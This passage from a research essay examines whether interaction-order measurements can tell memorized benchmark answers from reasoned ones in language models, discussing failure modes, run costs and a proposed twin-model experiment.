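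Merullo and colleagues study behaviour in aggregate rather than single examples. The input curvature in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* has a similar limit. It tracked memorization across a whole image generator, but at a single image it did not reflect how many copies of that image were in the training data.

### How an interaction signal could fail

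A detector based on interactions would flag an answer if too much of its strength came from high-order effects, but recall in language models often doesn't depend on such effects. For example, Gemini 3 Flash can recite a repair from a task's identifier alone. If a tester treats the identifier as one feature, the whole effect has order one.

Any one of several cues can also be enough to trigger a memory. If there are five such cues, each a distinctive word, an OR interaction describes them with a single term of order five, while AND interactions alone need 31 terms of orders one to five. Adding redundant cues can therefore make recall look more complex, although each cue still works alone. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the important cues were names in the code, which a tester who masks only words in the bug report would miss.

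Shortcuts cause the opposite error. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can score well by choosing long options. This strategy takes few features and works on new questions from the same test, so the detector would not flag the model. Using a comparison network could miss the shortcut too, because that network would probably learn it as well. Spiesberger and colleagues' models may have learned something similar from semantic duplicates.

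Difficult questions could be the most serious problem. Suppose a logic puzzle has ten clues and a unique solution only if the solver knows all ten. A model that reasons through the puzzle and becomes confident only when every clue is visible produces a single AND interaction of order ten, and so does a model that has memorized the complete puzzle. Parity is the extreme case of a rule that needs every feature. Real models probably gain some confidence from partial clues, but the more facts a problem combines, the more a reasoned solution will look like memorization.

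If the model recognizes such a puzzle from two unusual names, recall could even look simpler than reasoning. The signal would then be reversed on the questions that testers care about most.

An average error rate can hide differences between hard and easy questions. In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flagged 90 of 900 solved answers. Suppose 180 of those 900 answers were to hard questions, with a false-alarm rate of 30%, and 720 were to easier ones, with a rate of 5%. The overall rate is still 10% (54 + 36 = 90 false flags), but hard questions account for 60% of the false flags. Dropping the flagged answers would make the model look worse at hard questions than it is.

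Masking can also make a model refuse to answer, because a mathematics question with half its words missing is often no longer a question. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Suppose a model refuses to answer whenever fewer than seven of ten features are visible, and otherwise gives the right answer. All its AND interactions then have order seven or higher. These interactions result from the refusals and would appear whether or not the model had memorized the answer.

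### The cost

Measuring interactions among ten features takes 1,024 runs per item, so a test with 1,000 items takes about a million runs. Asking each question once in its original form and once in each of five reworded versions takes 6,000 runs.

The extra computation is a much bigger obstacle for programming agents. In Chen and colleagues' study, DeepSeek-v4-Flash read about 1.05 million tokens per task on average. Running one task with 1,024 different masks would therefore require more than a billion tokens of reading, and running all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified this way would require over 500 billion.

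Ten is also a small number of features for a long prompt. Lou and colleagues suggest choosing the meaningful words, but this may leave out the cue that triggers the recall. For 100 features, Butler and colleagues report that SPEX needs about 20,000 runs per item and ProxySPEX about a tenth as many. Closed models often don't provide answer probabilities, so testers would have to estimate them from repeated attempts, which further multiplies the number of runs.

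Using interactions only to check answers already flagged by a faster method would take less computation. If such a method had raised the 170 flags in the earlier example, checking those answers would take about 174,000 runs. If the interaction test had the same error rates as before and its mistakes were independent of the first method's, it would confirm 64 of the 80 correct flags and 9 of the 90 false ones, so 88% of the remaining flags would be right. The mistakes may well not be independent, however, because hard questions could cause errors in both methods.

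### Twin models

Researchers could settle the question by training two models on the same data, adding certain test items to one model's training set, and measuring both models' interactions on those items. No published study seems to have done this, although two projects have already built most of what it would need.

The first project, *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), released pairs of language models in two sizes, 1 billion and 8 billion weights. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other trained on the same text with added material, including questions from standard tests. The researchers inserted each question 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, chosen at random. On some tests, a single copy raised accuracy on the inserted questions. Accuracy on the questions left out mostly did not improve, and sometimes fell, so the gains came largely from memorization.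 The models, training data and code are public, so anyone with enough computing power could now measure interactions in these models.

In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) instead trained two small add-ons for the same model, each on the answers to a different half of a test, so every item had one version of the model that was trained on its answer and one that wasn't. Each of the 2,048 items shows a meaningless key and four possible values, and a model can learn which value belongs to the key only through training. Across two models and two types of programming task, training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points, from close to the 25% expected by guessing.

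Singh designed the test so that the gains came purely from recall, yet they were nearly the same after the tasks were reworded, probably because the key stayed the same. Singh did not measure interactions, but recall in this test needs little more than the key, so most of the effect should be of low order. Rewording and interaction order could therefore both fail to reveal recall on the same items.

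A decisive experiment could combine the two designs:

1. Split a large set of new questions at random into two halves. Train several pairs of models in which one model sees the first half, in varying numbers of copies, and the other sees the second half.
2. Class a correct answer as recalled if models that saw the question usually get it right and those that didn't usually get it wrong. This is more reliable than estimating influence.
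3. Measure the interactions on every question in both kinds of model, with the same features and masks.
4. Let the detector judge each answer using only the model that gave it, as in a real audit, and compare its error rates with those of reworded questions on the same items.
5. Report the error rates separately for easy and hard questions.

Several pairs are necessary because, as Ootani's experiments showed, a single training run can mislead.

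Results need to be broken down by difficulty because the questions counted as recalled will be harder on average. An easy question that every model solves without having seen it can't count as recalled. Comparing the two kinds of model on the same question holds difficulty constant, so it shows whether the detector finds recall or only difficulty.

The proposal would gain strong support if exposure to a question consistently raised the order of a model's interactions on that question, at every level of difficulty, but only when the model's answer depended on the exposure. The detector would also have to be more accurate than testing the model with reworded questions, or catch recalled answers that rewording misses. It should work with other choices of features, and when a single word can trigger recall.

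The result would count against the proposal if exposure left the spectrum unchanged, or raised the order on some questions and lowered it on others. It would also count against the proposal if the order rose equally on questions the model could have solved without exposure, because the signal would then reflect exposure and not dependence on it. And if the detector worked only as well as five reworded questions, testers would have no reason to do 1,024 runs.

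Alternatively, the order may rise on average but vary too much between questions for it to show whether any single answer was recalled. The measurement could still help estimate how much of a score comes from recall, as long as the false-alarm rate stays the same across tests.

A thousand correct answers would be enough to estimate the error rates usefully. If 100 were recalled and 900 solved, a measured detection rate of 80% would have a standard error of 4 percentage points, and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a standard error of 1 point. For one pair of models and ten features, the measurements would take about two million runs on short questions. Hubble's test questions are mostly short and need little reasoning, so the trial would also need new problems that take several steps to solve.
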